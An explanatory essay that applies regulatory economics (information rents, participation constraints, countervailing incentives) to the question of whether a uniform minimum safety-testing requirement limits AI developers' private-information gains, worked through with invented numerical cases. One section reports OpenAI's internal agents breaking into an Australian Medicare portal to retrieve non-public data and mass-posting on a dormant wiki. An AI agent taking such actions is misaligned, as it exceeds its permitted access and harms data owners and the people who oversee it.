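# Can a Uniform Minimum Safety-Testing Requirement Reduce the Information Rents of AI Developers?

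## What is an information rent, and how could a safety regulator come to pay one?

An information rent is the extra gain a firm makes because it knows something about itself that its regulator does not. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s for monopolies such as telephone and electricity companies, whose managers know their true costs better than the officials who set their prices. The idea also applies, with some changes, to artificial intelligence. A company that builds an AI system has usually seen how it behaves in training and tests, while a regulator deciding whether the system may go on sale has mostly seen what the company chose to show.

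One possible remedy is a uniform minimum, or floor, on the amount of safety testing every covered developer must do. The floor would be set above the level that would be efficient if the regulator knew what each developer knows. It is meant to reduce the developers' gain and separate safe developers from risky ones. No published model of AI regulation appears to prove that it would do so, so anyone judging the claim has to rely on the general theory, which is easiest to follow in an ordinary purchase.

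### A contractor paid too much

Suppose a city wants a bridge inspected, and the job would cost the only contractor in town either $60,000 or $100,000, depending on its equipment. The contractor knows which, but the city does not. Economists call this privately known cost the contractor's type. The contractor's outside option, which is what it earns from the city if it turns the job down, is zero.

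Two conditions limit what the city can do. The participation constraint requires that the contractor do at least as well by taking the job as by walking away, so an offer of $60,000 loses the contractor whose cost is $100,000. The incentive constraint requires that no type of contractor gain by choosing the terms meant for another. If the city asks the contractor what the job costs and pays that amount, the low-cost contractor will answer "$100,000", which violates the incentive constraint.

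So the city pays $100,000, which is $40,000 too much if the contractor is the low-cost type. That $40,000 is the information rent. The contractor receives it only because the city cannot tell it apart from a higher-cost firm.

The city could avoid paying the rent by offering $60,000 and accepting that the bridge may go uninspected. If the two possible costs are equally likely and the city cares only about what it gets for its money, the low offer is better on average as long as the inspection is worth less than $140,000 to the city. Above that value, the city does better to make the higher offer, even though it knows it may be paying a rent.

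### Where the theory comes from

The economists Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, gave the problem its general form. Their monopolist reports its cost, and the regulator sets a price and a subsidy based on the report. The regulator maximizes a weighted sum of the firm's profit and the consumers' surplus, which is the value buyers get beyond the price they pay. Baron and Myerson note that if the regulator gave the firm the whole social surplus and let it set the price, the firm would choose the efficient price. But consumers would get none of the surplus. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), a background paper to that year's economics prize, points out that governments usually care about who gets the money, which rules this solution out. The regulator therefore has to give up some efficiency to reduce the firm's rent.

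Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, added two realistic features. The regulator can see what the firm finally spent, and the firm can lower that figure by working harder, which the regulator cannot see. In the simplified version that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences presents, the government buys a single public good. The firm's cost is C = β − e, where β is its type (a low β means an efficient firm) and e is effort. The manager's gain is

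U = t − C − ψ(e),

where t is the government's payment and ψ(e) is the burden of the effort. If the good is worth S to consumers, the regulator maximises

S + U − (1 + λ)t = S − C − ψ(e) − λt.

The cost of public funds, λ, is the extra loss to society from each unit of money the regulator pays out. This loss occurs because taxes distort the economy. If we assume λ is 0.3, the city's $40,000 overpayment costs society $12,000. The $40,000 itself only moves from taxpayers to the contractor.

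In the best scheme Laffont and Tirole found, every type except the least efficient earns a rent, and every type except the most efficient works less hard than it would under full information. The regulator could eliminate the rents by reimbursing all costs, but then no manager would have a reason to keep costs down. Some rent therefore remains even under the best possible regulation, and reducing it is an improvement only if the regulator does not give up something worth more in exchange.

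The size of the problem also depends on what the regulator can find out afterwards. In Baron and Besanko's *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (1984), the regulator audits a firm that has reported high costs and orders a refund if the true costs turn out to be lower. Such audits make overstating costs less attractive.

### What an AI developer knows

An AI developer's type is what it knows about its own risk. In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, Fryer describes asymmetric information as the basic challenge of regulating the industry, since the regulator often cannot observe a company's costs, motives or daily conduct. Some proposals for AI oversight deliberately rely on the company's superior knowledge. A safety case, for example, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The developer writes it, a reviewer checks it, and a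 decision-maker such as a regulator acts on it. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) count the method's use of developers' expertise as an advantage, but that expertise is also the source of the gap in knowledge between developer and regulator.

The incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 show how wide the gap can be. On 19 June, Australian time, one of its internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves, here on the web) was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after going back through its agents' records. On 10 September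 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff there noticed the message the next afternoon.

For most of the first eight weeks of the delay, OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach either. From 12 August at the latest until 10 September, about four weeks, the company knew and the government did not. OpenAI had private information in the economists' sense only during those later weeks.

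The government was also unlikely to close the gap on its own. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Kwon said the company had held back because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both acknowledged that notifying authorities was at their own discretion.

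The Medicare case was one of many incidents. OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 by 16 October. Most dated from May or June, and *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. Outsiders sometimes found incidents before OpenAI had disclosed them. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes how researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

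All this is good evidence of a knowledge gap but weak evidence of a rent, because a rent requires that the company gain from the gap. The Medicare breach broke no Australian law in force at the time, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, so OpenAI did not avoid a fine by staying silent for four weeks. It may have avoided some embarrassment, though the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complaining about the delay itself. Once a regulator starts to set duties according to risk, a developer has something definite to gain from looking safer than it is.

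### How much testing is efficient?

Testing here means any costly work that uncovers harmful behaviour before release. The cost can be large. According to Information Age, OpenAI says it is spending more than US$500,000 a day just to review its records for possible misbehaviour by agents. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that efforts to improve alignment, meaning how reliably the models act as intended, now use a "low double-digit percentage" of the company's computing power.

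The efficient level of testing is the amount that the regulator would require if it knew the developer's type. Suppose a system has a probability p of containing a dangerous defect, the defect would do damage D after release, q units of testing find it with probability F(q), and each unit costs c. Suppose also that the developer can repair whatever the tests find at no further cost. Testing should then continue until the next unit costs as much as the harm it can be expected to prevent:

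p · D · F′(q) = c.

A riskier system calls for more testing, and a system that is expensive to test calls for less.

In an example with invented numbers, a defect would do $1 billion of damage. The chance that a system contains a defect is 4% if its developer is safe and 16% if its developer is risky, and the two types of developer are equally common. Each round of testing costs $15 million and has a 50% chance of finding a defect that earlier rounds missed.

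| Round of testing | Harm prevented, safe type ($ million) | Harm prevented, risky type ($ million) | Average ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| 3 | 5 | 20 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 10 | 6.25 |

A round is worth running if it prevents more than $15 million of expected harm, so the efficient level is one round for the safe developer and three for the risky one. If both must run the same number, the best choice is two rounds, which is the common efficient level.

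Suppose release is worth $100 million to either developer before testing costs, the outside option is worth zero, and developers bear none of the damage. A regulator that could observe each developer's type would require one round from the safe developer, leaving it $85 million, and three from the risky developer, leaving it $55 million. If the regulator has to rely on what developers report, both will claim to be safe. The risky developer then runs one round and keeps $85 million, and the extra $30 million it gains because the regulator doesn't know its type is its information rent. Skipping the other two rounds also exposes the public to an extra $60 million of expected harm.

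The safe developer also makes $85 million, but none of that is an information rent, because the developer would earn the same under a regulator that knew everything. An information rent is only the part of the profit that depends on the regulator's ignorance.

### Hidden risk and hidden testing costs

In the illustration, both developers pay the same for a round of testing, but the regulator cannot see how risky each one is. The risky developer has a reason to mislead the regulator, and it does so by understating its risk. In Baron and Myerson's model, the regulator cannot see the monopolist's costs, so the monopolist gains by overstating them. An AI developer could have the same incentive if the regulator compensated developers for testing or excused those that found it too burdensome. A company with cheap, well-organised testing would then profit by describing it as expensive.

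The damage differs too. Overpaying a company whose tests are cheap wastes money, whereas waving through a risky system leaves people exposed to harm.

In practice, a developer's risk and its compliance costs may well be correlated. A risky system probably costs more to bring up to a given standard, because its developer has to fix the problems that tests find and then test again. The safe developer then has lower costs, so under a scheme that compensates developers for their costs, it can collect a rent by posing as risky. Anyone who claims that a testing rule reduces the information rent of AI developers has to specify which developer earns the rent and what that developer is hiding. They also have to specify how the cost gap between safe and risky developers grows as the required testing increases, because the size of the rent depends on it.

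### Paying without cash

A safety regulator rarely pays the companies it oversees. Other regulators are often in the same position, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences observes that they rarely have the legal power to tax or subsidise a firm that sells directly to consumers. A firm can still earn an information rent without such payments. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) reworks the Baron and Myerson problem with payments ruled out, and finds conditions under which the best policy is a cap on the firm's price. A cap high enough to keep a high-cost firm in business leaves a lower-cost firm with a wider margin, and this extra margin is a rent paid by the firm's customers.

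For an AI developer, the most valuable thing a regulator can grant is probably permission to release. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) models how a regulator could grant it. A provider knows how its system performs, which is its type, while the regulator sees only a sample of results. The provider pays an entry fee and picks a licence, which caps the price it may charge based on those results. The rules work if a provider that breaks the standard cannot expect to earn back the fee under any licence, while one that meets the standard can expect to earn more than the fee. The reward is access to the market, so the regulator pays out no public money. Singh and colleagues want to admit compliant providers and exclude the rest, which is a different goal from limiting what compliant providers earn.

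A regulator can also pay a developer by lightening its duties, as with the $30 million in the illustration. To stop the risky developer from posing as safe, the regulator could make the honest choice more attractive, but it would have to attach a benefit worth at least $30 million to the three-round treatment. Faster permission or protection from liability might be enough. Australia may soon offer a modest form of liability protection. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government plans a dedicated AI regulator with significant penalties, and according to HeadTopics, companies that report incidents promptly can expect some protection from those penalties. The regulator would also independently evaluate AI models for risks. If taxpayers pay for these evaluations, and they replace work that a developer would otherwise have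 had to fund, the developer receives a subsidy in kind.

Subsidised testing is the only one of these rewards that clearly uses public money, so it is the only one to which λ applies in the way Laffont and Tirole intended. Protection from liability can leave victims without compensation, and lighter duties leave the public with more risk. The usual argument for reducing rents, that tax money is expensive to raise, therefore does not automatically apply to AI safety. In the illustration, the regulator spends nothing, and the objection to the risky developer's $30 million is that it comes with $60 million of expected harm.

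## When does a higher testing requirement cut the rent, and when does it raise it?

Whether a higher testing requirement cuts or raises the rent depends mostly on which developer is harder to keep in the scheme. It cuts the rent if that is the safe developer, and normally raises it if that is the risky one. A model with two developers shows why. It is an illustration based on standard theory and invented numbers, with amounts in millions of dollars.

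The regulator sets one requirement, t units of testing, and gives the same payment, T, to every developer that meets it. The payment could be cash, free use of a government testing team, or anything else that costs public money. A unit of testing costs the safe developer 1 and the risky developer 3, because the risky developer has more faults to fix. The regulator knows these figures but cannot tell which developer is which. It wants both to stay in the scheme because it cannot oversee a developer that leaves.

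Both developers face the same terms, so neither can gain by posing as the other, and the incentive constraint holds automatically. That leaves the two participation constraints. If the safe developer's outside option is worth u_S and the risky developer's is worth u_R, the payment must satisfy

T − t ≥ u_S and T − 3t ≥ u_R.

The regulator pays the smallest payment T that meets both conditions. Developers may test more than the minimum but have no reason to, because the payment stays the same.

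### Case A: neither developer has an alternative

Suppose both outside options are zero. The risky developer then needs at least 3t to take part, so the regulator pays T = 3t. The safe developer receives the same amount, spends only t on testing, and keeps 2t as rent. Raising the requirement from 5 units to 8 therefore raises the payment from 15 to 24 and the safe developer's rent from 10 to 16.

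A regulator that wanted to shrink this rent would therefore require less testing, which is consistent with the general theory. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, work through a version of the Baron and Myerson problem in which a monopolist's cost per unit is either low or high. The low-cost firm's rent equals the difference in unit cost multiplied by the quantity that the high-cost firm would sell. The regulator reduces the rent by letting the high-cost firm charge more than its unit cost. Customers then buy less from that firm, so the low-cost firm gains less by pretending to be high-cost. Applied to testing instead of output, the same reasoning puts the best requirement below the efficient level, which is the opposite of what the claim about uniform minimums requires.

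### Case B: the safe developer has a good alternative

Now suppose the safe developer could earn 20 outside the scheme, while the risky developer could still earn nothing. As long as the requirement is below 10 units, the safe developer is the harder one to keep. The regulator has to pay T = t + 20, and the risky developer collects the same payment. After spending 3t on testing, it keeps

t + 20 − 3t = 20 − 2t.

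This rent is 10 at 5 units and zero at 10 units. For each extra unit, the regulator has to raise the payment by only 1, which is what the unit costs the safe developer. The risky developer also receives the extra 1 but has to spend 3.

Beyond 10 units, the risky developer becomes the harder one to keep, the payment is again 3t, and any further increase in the requirement raises the safe developer's rent.

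| Requirement | Payment, case A | Rent, case A | Payment, case B | Rent, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 10 (safe) | 25 | 10 (risky) |
| 8 | 24 | 16 (safe) | 28 | 4 (risky) |
| 10 | 30 | 20 (safe) | 30 | 0 |
| 12 | 36 | 24 (safe) | 36 | 4 (safe) |

The same calculation works for any costs that rise in proportion to testing. If a unit costs the safe developer c_S and the risky developer c_R, a higher requirement cuts the rent only while

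u_S − u_R > (c_R − c_S) · t.

A higher minimum reduces the rent only if the gap in outside options exceeds the cost gap times the amount of testing. This condition becomes harder to meet as the requirement rises, so even where raising the minimum reduces the rent at first, it eventually stops doing so.

### Which case is more like AI?

An AI developer's most obvious alternative is to release its system in a country that requires no tests. If customers there cannot tell a safe system from a risky one, the safe and risky developers earn the same, so the gap in their outside options is zero and the rent behaves as in case A. The payment is higher because it must match what the developers could earn abroad, but the safe developer still gains 2t.

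A gap opens only if the outside world rewards safety, or something that tends to accompany it. Foreign customers might have their own ways of checking a system, or safe developers might be better-run companies with more profitable uses for their engineers. In the more general literature, *Participation constraints in discontinuous adverse selection models* (Martimort and Stole, 2022) lists competition from rival principals (a principal is whoever sets the terms, here the regulator), ownership of productive assets, and fixed costs that differ by type among the reasons to drop the usual assumption of equal outside options. For AI, a rival principal could be another government that offers safe developers a better deal.

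A risky developer might instead earn more outside the scheme than a safe one, if cutting corners made its system more capable. Suppose the risky developer's outside option is 20 and the safe one's is zero. The payment must then be 3t + 20, and the safe developer's rent is 2t + 20, or 30 at a requirement of 5 units. This case is worse for the claim than case A, because the rent starts higher and still grows with every unit.

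There appear to be no estimates of these outside options for AI developers, so it is unclear which case is most common. Case B requires the threat to leave to be stronger for safe developers than for risky ones, by enough to outweigh the difference in their testing costs. A regulator therefore can't assume case B just because developers threaten to leave.

### Case C: developers that differ only in the harm they cause

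So far the risky developer has also had higher testing costs. Suppose instead that each unit of testing costs 2 for both developers, both outside options are zero, and the developers differ only in the harm their systems would do to other people. The regulator pays T = 2t, which covers each developer's costs exactly. Neither earns a rent at any level of testing, so a higher minimum cannot reduce rents.

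The two developers also make the same choice, because they face the same costs and payment under any terms the regulator offers, and the difference between them doesn't affect their payoffs. *Countervailing Incentives in Adverse Selection Models* (Aguirre and Beitia, 2014) shows more generally that if a firm's type doesn't affect its payoff under the full-information policy, the regulator can carry out that policy without knowing the type. Armstrong and Sappington's example is a monopolist that knows more than its regulator about customer demand, but whose fixed cost and constant cost per unit are public. The regulator can set the price equal to the unit cost and reimburse the fixed cost, and the firm breaks even whether demand is high or low.

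Liability makes developers pay for some of the harm they cause. Take the two developers from the earlier example, with their 4% and 16% chances of a $1 billion defect. Each round of testing halves those chances. Suppose that each developer must pay a tenth of any damage, that their outside options are zero, and that the regulator's payment has to cover both the testing and the expected damages. After one round, the safe developer expects to pay $2 million in damages and the risky one $8 million. The payment has to cover the risky developer's costs, so the safe one gains $6 million. The gain falls to $3 million after two rounds and $1.5 million after three.

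Here a higher requirement cuts the rent even though the outside options are equal, because testing makes the two systems more alike. The condition for case B assumed that the cost gap grows with testing, but the gap shrinks when the safe developer's advantage comes from lower expected damages. This is probably the most natural way for the claim to hold in AI, although it requires a liability rule that makes developers pay, and the rent may be small. A third round would reduce the average rent by $0.75 million. With λ at 0.3, that reduction is worth $225,000 per developer to the public, but the round costs $15 million and prevents only $12.5 million of harm on average.

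### How high should the requirement be?

Reducing the rent is only one of the regulator's aims, since it also cares about the harm that tests prevent and the resources they use up. Suppose safe and risky developers are equally common, and that the average benefit of one more unit of testing is 7 − t. The benefit is then close to 7 for the first units and falls to zero after the seventh. The cost of public funds, λ, is 0.3, a figure that Armstrong and Sappington cite for developed countries. As in Laffont and Tirole's model, the regulator maximizes

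total benefit − testing costs − λT.

An extra unit of testing costs the two developers an average of 2. In each situation, the regulator should raise the requirement until the benefit of another unit equals this average cost plus λ times the resulting increase in the average payment.

If the regulator knew each developer's type but still applied one requirement, it could pay each of them just enough to take part. Another unit would then raise the average payment by 2, so the best requirement solves

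7 − t = 2 + 0.3 × 2,

which gives t = 4.4. This is the common efficient level. In case A, the regulator must pay both developers an extra 3 per unit. The right-hand side becomes 2 + 0.3 × 3, and the best requirement falls to 4.1. In case B, the regulator pays both an extra 1 per unit, the right-hand side becomes 2 + 0.3 × 1, and the best requirement rises to 4.7.

So the claim can be true. In case B, a regulator that cannot observe types should set a uniform minimum above the common efficient level to reduce the information rent. The increase is modest, from 4.4 to 4.7. It reduces the risky developer's rent from 11.2 to 10.6 and improves the regulator's objective by 0.045, or $45,000 per developer. Eliminating the rest of the rent would be too expensive, because it would take 10 units of testing, and the last three would cost the developers 6 on average while preventing no harm.

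The size of the adjustment depends on λ. If public money had no extra cost, the best requirement would be 5 units in all three situations, because the rent would only be a transfer from taxpayers to developers. Armstrong and Sappington report an estimate that λ is well above 1 in less developed countries. At λ = 1, the best requirement would be 3 units under full information, 2 in case A and 4 in case B. The requirement in case B would then be higher than under full information, but lower than the 5 units that would be best if public money had no extra cost. Whether a floor is "above the efficient level" can therefore depend on whether that level takes the cost of raising taxes into account.

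A regulator might also dislike rents because it cares less about developers' profits than about everyone else's welfare, as in Baron and Myerson's model. Suppose it values each dollar of developers' gains at 70 cents, and λ is zero. The full-information requirement is then 5, and the best requirement is 4.7 in case A and 5.3 in case B. These levels differ from those above, but accounting for the rent moves the requirement in the same direction and by the same amount.

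### How large must the gap in outside options be?

Cases A and B are two points in a range of cases. If the risky developer's outside option stays at zero and λ stays at 0.3, the best requirement varies with the safe developer's outside option as follows.

| Safe developer's outside option | Best requirement | Payment | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1 | 12.3 | 8.2 (safe) |
| 6 | 4.1 | 12.3 | 2.2 (safe) |
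| 8.8 | 4.4 | 13.2 | 0 |
| 12 | 4.7 | 16.7 | 2.6 (risky) |
| 20 | 4.7 | 24.7 | 10.6 (risky) |

The best requirement is above the common efficient level only if the safe developer's outside option is worth more than 8.8, which is the cost gap of 2 multiplied by the efficient level of 4.4. A regulator can therefore check this condition without working out the best policy under private information. It needs to know only the level it would choose under full information and whether the gap in outside options exceeds the cost gap at that level. For a continuous range of types, Aguirre and Beitia's main theorem similarly uses only the full-information solution to establish whether some types would want to overstate their private information while others would want to understate it.

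The payments in the table are a reason not to welcome case B, where a high minimum helps to reduce the rent but the scheme is expensive to run. As the safe developer's outside option rises from 0 to 6, its rent falls from 8.2 to 2.2, but only because rent is measured relative to the outside option. The regulator still pays 12.3. With an outside option of 20, the regulator pays twice as much as in case A.

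### A smaller rent is not money saved

When a higher minimum reduces the rent in case B, the lost rent goes into testing rather than back to the taxpayer. Suppose the regulator raises the requirement from 5 units to 8, and its payment to each developer rises from 25 to 28. The risky developer receives 3 more but spends 9 more on testing, so its rent falls by 6, from 10 to 4. The safe developer receives 3 more and spends all of it on testing.

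On average, the higher requirement uses an extra 6 in staff time, computing power and repairs, and prevents only 2 of harm. The additional public spending has a further cost of 0.9. The higher requirement cuts the rent by more than half, but it makes society worse off by 4.9 per developer.

Spending on tests is a real cost because it uses engineers and computers that could have done other work, whereas the rent only changes hands. In case B, a higher minimum helps because the payment rises more slowly than the average cost of testing. Each extra unit raises the payment by 1 instead of the 2 that a fully informed regulator would have to add. At λ = 0.3, this difference is worth 0.3 per unit, which is the only benefit of the higher minimum apart from the harm that the tests prevent.

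If the regulator pays nothing, even that benefit disappears. In the earlier example without payments, a common requirement of two rounds would leave each developer with $70 million of the $100 million that release is worth. The risky developer would keep $55 million if the regulator knew its risk, so it still gains $15 million from the regulator's ignorance. A uniform minimum of three rounds would remove that gain.

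Here the high floor does eliminate a rent, and this does not depend on outside options as long as both developers still find release worthwhile. But the third round costs $15 million per developer and prevents $12.5 million of harm on average, and eliminating the rent saves no tax money. The safe developer ends up with $55 million instead of the $85 million it would keep under full information. A regulator could defend the policy if it particularly objected to risky developers profiting from secrecy, or if it thought the estimates of harm were too low.

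Some of these rents may also have a benefit. In both case A and case B, the safe developer's profit inside the scheme exceeds the risky developer's by 2t, because they receive the same payment and their costs differ by 2 per unit. In case A, this difference is the rent. The model treats types as fixed, but if a risky developer could become safe by investing in better engineering, the difference would be its reward for doing so, and a higher requirement would increase that reward.

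### Countervailing incentives

The idea that a regulator might ask for more than the efficient level to limit a rent goes back to *Countervailing incentives in agency problems* (Lewis and Sappington, 1989). In the Baron and Myerson model, a firm always wants to overstate its costs. Lewis and Sappington considered a firm that also has a reason to understate them, which is the countervailing incentive of the title. The regulator sees neither the firm's cost per unit nor its fixed cost, but knows that one is higher when the other is lower, as when expensive machinery makes each unit cheaper to produce.

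The two incentives can cancel out, as in this invented example. Suppose a firm's unit cost is either 1 or 3, and its fixed cost is 18 higher if its unit cost is 1. Customers buy 10 units at a price of 1, or 8 units at a price of 3. The regulator sets the price equal to the unit cost the firm reports, and reimburses the fixed cost of a firm with that unit cost.

If the firm with low unit costs claims that they are high, it earns 2 extra on each of 8 units, or 16. But that claim also implies a low fixed cost, so its reimbursement falls by 18 and it loses 2 overall. If the firm with high unit costs claims that they are low, its reimbursement rises by 18, but it loses 2 on each of 10 units and also ends up 2 worse off. Neither firm lies, so the regulator gets the full-information outcome without paying any rent. In Armstrong and Sappington's two-cost version of the model, this happens whenever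 the difference in fixed costs lies between what the first firm would gain on its units by lying, here 16, and what the second would lose, here 20.

If the difference in fixed costs is smaller than 16, the firm with low unit costs is tempted to overstate them, and the regulator responds by reducing the other firm's output, as in case A. If the difference is larger than 20, the firm with high unit costs is tempted to understate them. For example, if the difference is 25, that firm gains 5 by lying, since its reimbursement rises by 25 and it loses 20 on the units. The regulator can make the lie less profitable by setting the price below 1 for a firm that reports low unit costs. At a price of 0.5, customers buy 10.5 units. If the regulator adjusts the reimbursement so that an honest low-cost firm still breaks even, a firm that lies loses 21 on its units, and its net gain falls to 4. The extra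 output is inefficient, but the regulator accepts it because it reduces the rent.

Case B works the same way, with testing in place of output and the gap in outside options in place of the gap in fixed costs. The extra testing costs little for the safe developer and a lot for the risky one that wants the same terms. But Lewis and Sappington's regulator can vary prices and payments with the firm's report, which a uniform minimum doesn't allow. Their result supports requiring more than the efficient amount from the type that others want to imitate, but not necessarily from every type.

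Armstrong and Sappington also conclude that a regulator may gain by deliberately creating countervailing incentives. It could require technologies whose fixed costs are high when their unit costs are low, or give a firm freer access to unregulated markets if it reports that those markets are lucrative. An AI regulator could not get the same benefit just by improving the safe developer's outside option. In the two-developer example, a better outside option never lowers the payment, and beyond a certain point it raises it dollar for dollar.

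### More than two types

With two types, a regulator can eliminate all the rent by choosing exactly the right requirement, which is 10 units in case B. This result depends on there being only two types. A third developer might have testing costs of 2 per unit and safety between that of the other two. If the safe developer's outside option is still 20 and the risky developer's is still zero, the results of a 10-unit requirement depend on the middle developer's outside option.

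| Middle developer's outside option | Payment | Safe developer's rent | Middle developer's rent | Risky developer's rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 35 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

All the rents vanish only if the middle developer's outside option is exactly halfway between those of the other two. If it is lower, the middle developer earns a rent and the two extremes earn none. If it is higher, the middle developer becomes the hardest to keep, and both extremes earn a rent. In that case, a requirement of t units, where t is between 5 and 15, gives the safe developer t − 5 and the risky developer 15 − t. The total is always 10, so a higher minimum moves rent from the risky developer to the safe one without reducing the industry's information rents. A regulator that wanted to stop rewarding risk might still like that result.

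Economists have found both patterns in more general models. Aguirre and Beitia describe a 1995 model by Maggi and Rodríguez-Clare in which the firms at the two extremes earn nothing and those in between earn the most. In Lewis and Sappington's model with a continuous range of costs, an intermediate type earns nothing, and the regulator treats an interval of types around it identically. This interval is the closest the theory comes to a uniform requirement, but it covers only part of the range, and the types outside it still receive different terms.

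Jullien (2000), in *Participation constraints in adverse selection models*, treated the general case, letting the outside option vary with type in ways that earlier models had not. He characterized the best contract a principal could offer. Under it, the rent need not rise or fall steadily across types, and intermediate types may earn no rent or be left out. He also identified conditions under which the best contract gives different types different terms.

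Martimort and Stole restate Jullien's condition for the best policy and extend it to settings with sudden jumps, such as those that fixed costs create. When nothing jumps, the condition is

F(θ) − γ(θ) + ∂s/∂v = 0.

Here θ is the type, F(θ) is the share of firms with types up to θ, s is the surplus, and v is the rate at which the rent changes with type. The principal controls v through the amount it requires. Under full information, it would choose the v at which ∂s/∂v is zero. The difference between F and γ therefore determines how far the policy departs from the full-information one, and in which direction.

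The term γ(θ) is the share of the principal's total loss from participation constraints that comes from types below θ. If every firm has the same outside option, this loss usually comes entirely from the type at one end of the range. F − γ then has the same sign throughout, and the principal asks either too little of every type or too much of every type, except the type at the other end. If outside options differ between firms, the loss may come from other types or from several types, and the sign can change within the range.

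In case A of the two-developer example, the whole cost comes from keeping the risky developer, so the best requirement is below the efficient level of 4.4. In case B, it comes from keeping the safe developer, so the best requirement is above 4.4. When the safe developer's outside option is 8.8, the cost is split equally between the two developers. Since each type makes up half of the population, the two effects cancel and the best requirement is the efficient 4.4.

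Applied work in other fields also shows how much results depend on what is assumed about outside options. *Optimal contracts under adverse selection for staple goods* (2020) models an insurer whose customers' outside options depend on their risk. The insurer keeps only the riskier customers, whereas it would keep the safer ones if outside options were equal. In *An adverse selection approach to power pricing* (2017), an electricity seller serves the most efficient customers when outside options are equal, but may also serve some of the least efficient when they are not. Neither paper concerns testing, but their results suggest that a regulator that guesses wrongly about outside options could be wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size.

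### Has anyone derived the claim for AI?

Several recent papers contain parts of the argument. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models regulation as a minimum on the safety investment of AI developers, including those that adapt a general system for a particular field. But it takes these minimums as given, announced before the companies act, so it does not derive the level that a regulator with less information than the companies should choose.

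*Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) studies a principal that tests agents who know more than it does about their own chances. It defines the information rent as the total that agents gain by taking part. Under full information, the principal would adjust the rewards and costs so that no agent gained anything. To learn more about the agents' chances, the principal offers a choice of tests with different thresholds, which differs from setting one minimum for everyone.

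Singh and colleagues' licensing model is the closest to the regulatory setting, but their conditions do not require the regulator to keep a compliant provider's rent small.

None of these papers appears to combine a uniform testing minimum, private information about risk, and a regulator that tries to limit rents. They also don't seem to consider that safe developers may have better alternatives than risky ones, as the claim assumes in case B. For now, the argument for the claim in AI rests on an analogy with Lewis and Sappington's monopolist.

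## Can one requirement for everyone separate safe developers from risky ones?

A uniform minimum gives the regulator no information about developers that stay in the scheme and do exactly the required testing. In case B, a requirement of 10 units eliminates the rent, but the safe and risky developers each run 10 units of tests and collect 30, so the regulator still cannot tell them apart. The claim about uniform minimums is that they both lower rents and separate developers, but a minimum can do the first without the second.

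A single requirement can separate developers only if they respond to it differently. Some may leave the scheme, or test more than it requires. Test results may also reveal whether a developer is safe or risky. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that a higher certification standard can improve information and lower testing costs, though how much a regulator learns from results depends on the tests' accuracy.

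### Separation by exit

Suppose the regulator offers only permission to release, worth a fixed $36 million to either developer, and no longer adjusts a payment to keep everyone in the scheme. As before, a unit of testing costs the safe developer $1 million and the risky one $3 million. The safe developer's outside option is worth $20 million, and the risky one's is worth zero.

After t units of testing, the risky developer keeps 36 − 3t, so it leaves if the requirement is above 12. The safe developer keeps 36 − t, which is at least 20 if the requirement is 16 or less. If the requirement is between 12 and 16, only the safe developer stays, so staying reveals its type.

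If the safe developer's outside option is 28 instead of 20, it leaves once the requirement passes 8, while the risky developer still stays until 12.

| Requirement | Who stays if the safe developer's outside option is 20 | Who stays if it is 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Both | Both |
| 10 | Both | Risky only |
| 14 | Safe only | Neither |
| 18 | Neither | Neither |

In the right-hand column, no requirement keeps only the safe developer. A minimum of 10 would separate the two types, but it would keep only the risky one.

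This is awkward for the claim, because a good alternative for the safe developer is what made the rent fall in case B. The conflict is general in this model. A requirement can drive out only the risky developer if

u_S − u_R < (c_R − c_S) · t,

which is the reverse of the condition under which a higher minimum cuts the rent. The developer that determines the payment when the regulator wants to keep both is also the first to leave when the reward is fixed. So at any given requirement, a regulator can hope to reduce the rent by asking for slightly more, or to drive out only the risky developer, but not both. At 14 units, for example, a reward of 36 keeps only the safe developer if its outside option is 20, but a higher minimum stops cutting the rent at 10.

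*Inequality-Aware Regulation* (2026) finds a similar trade-off when a firm with privately known costs must offer products of a certain quality. In its model, raising the required quality increases the information rents of low-cost firms or the probability that the firm shuts down.

Exit also separates safe developers from risky ones better in a large market than in a small one. If permission is worth 60, the risky developer leaves when the requirement exceeds 20 units, while the safe one, which has an outside option of 20, leaves only when it exceeds 40. If permission is worth 24, the safe developer leaves above 4 units and the risky one above 8. The order reverses when permission is worth 30. A small country that copied a large country's testing rules could therefore lose its safe developers first, if their alternatives elsewhere were just as good.

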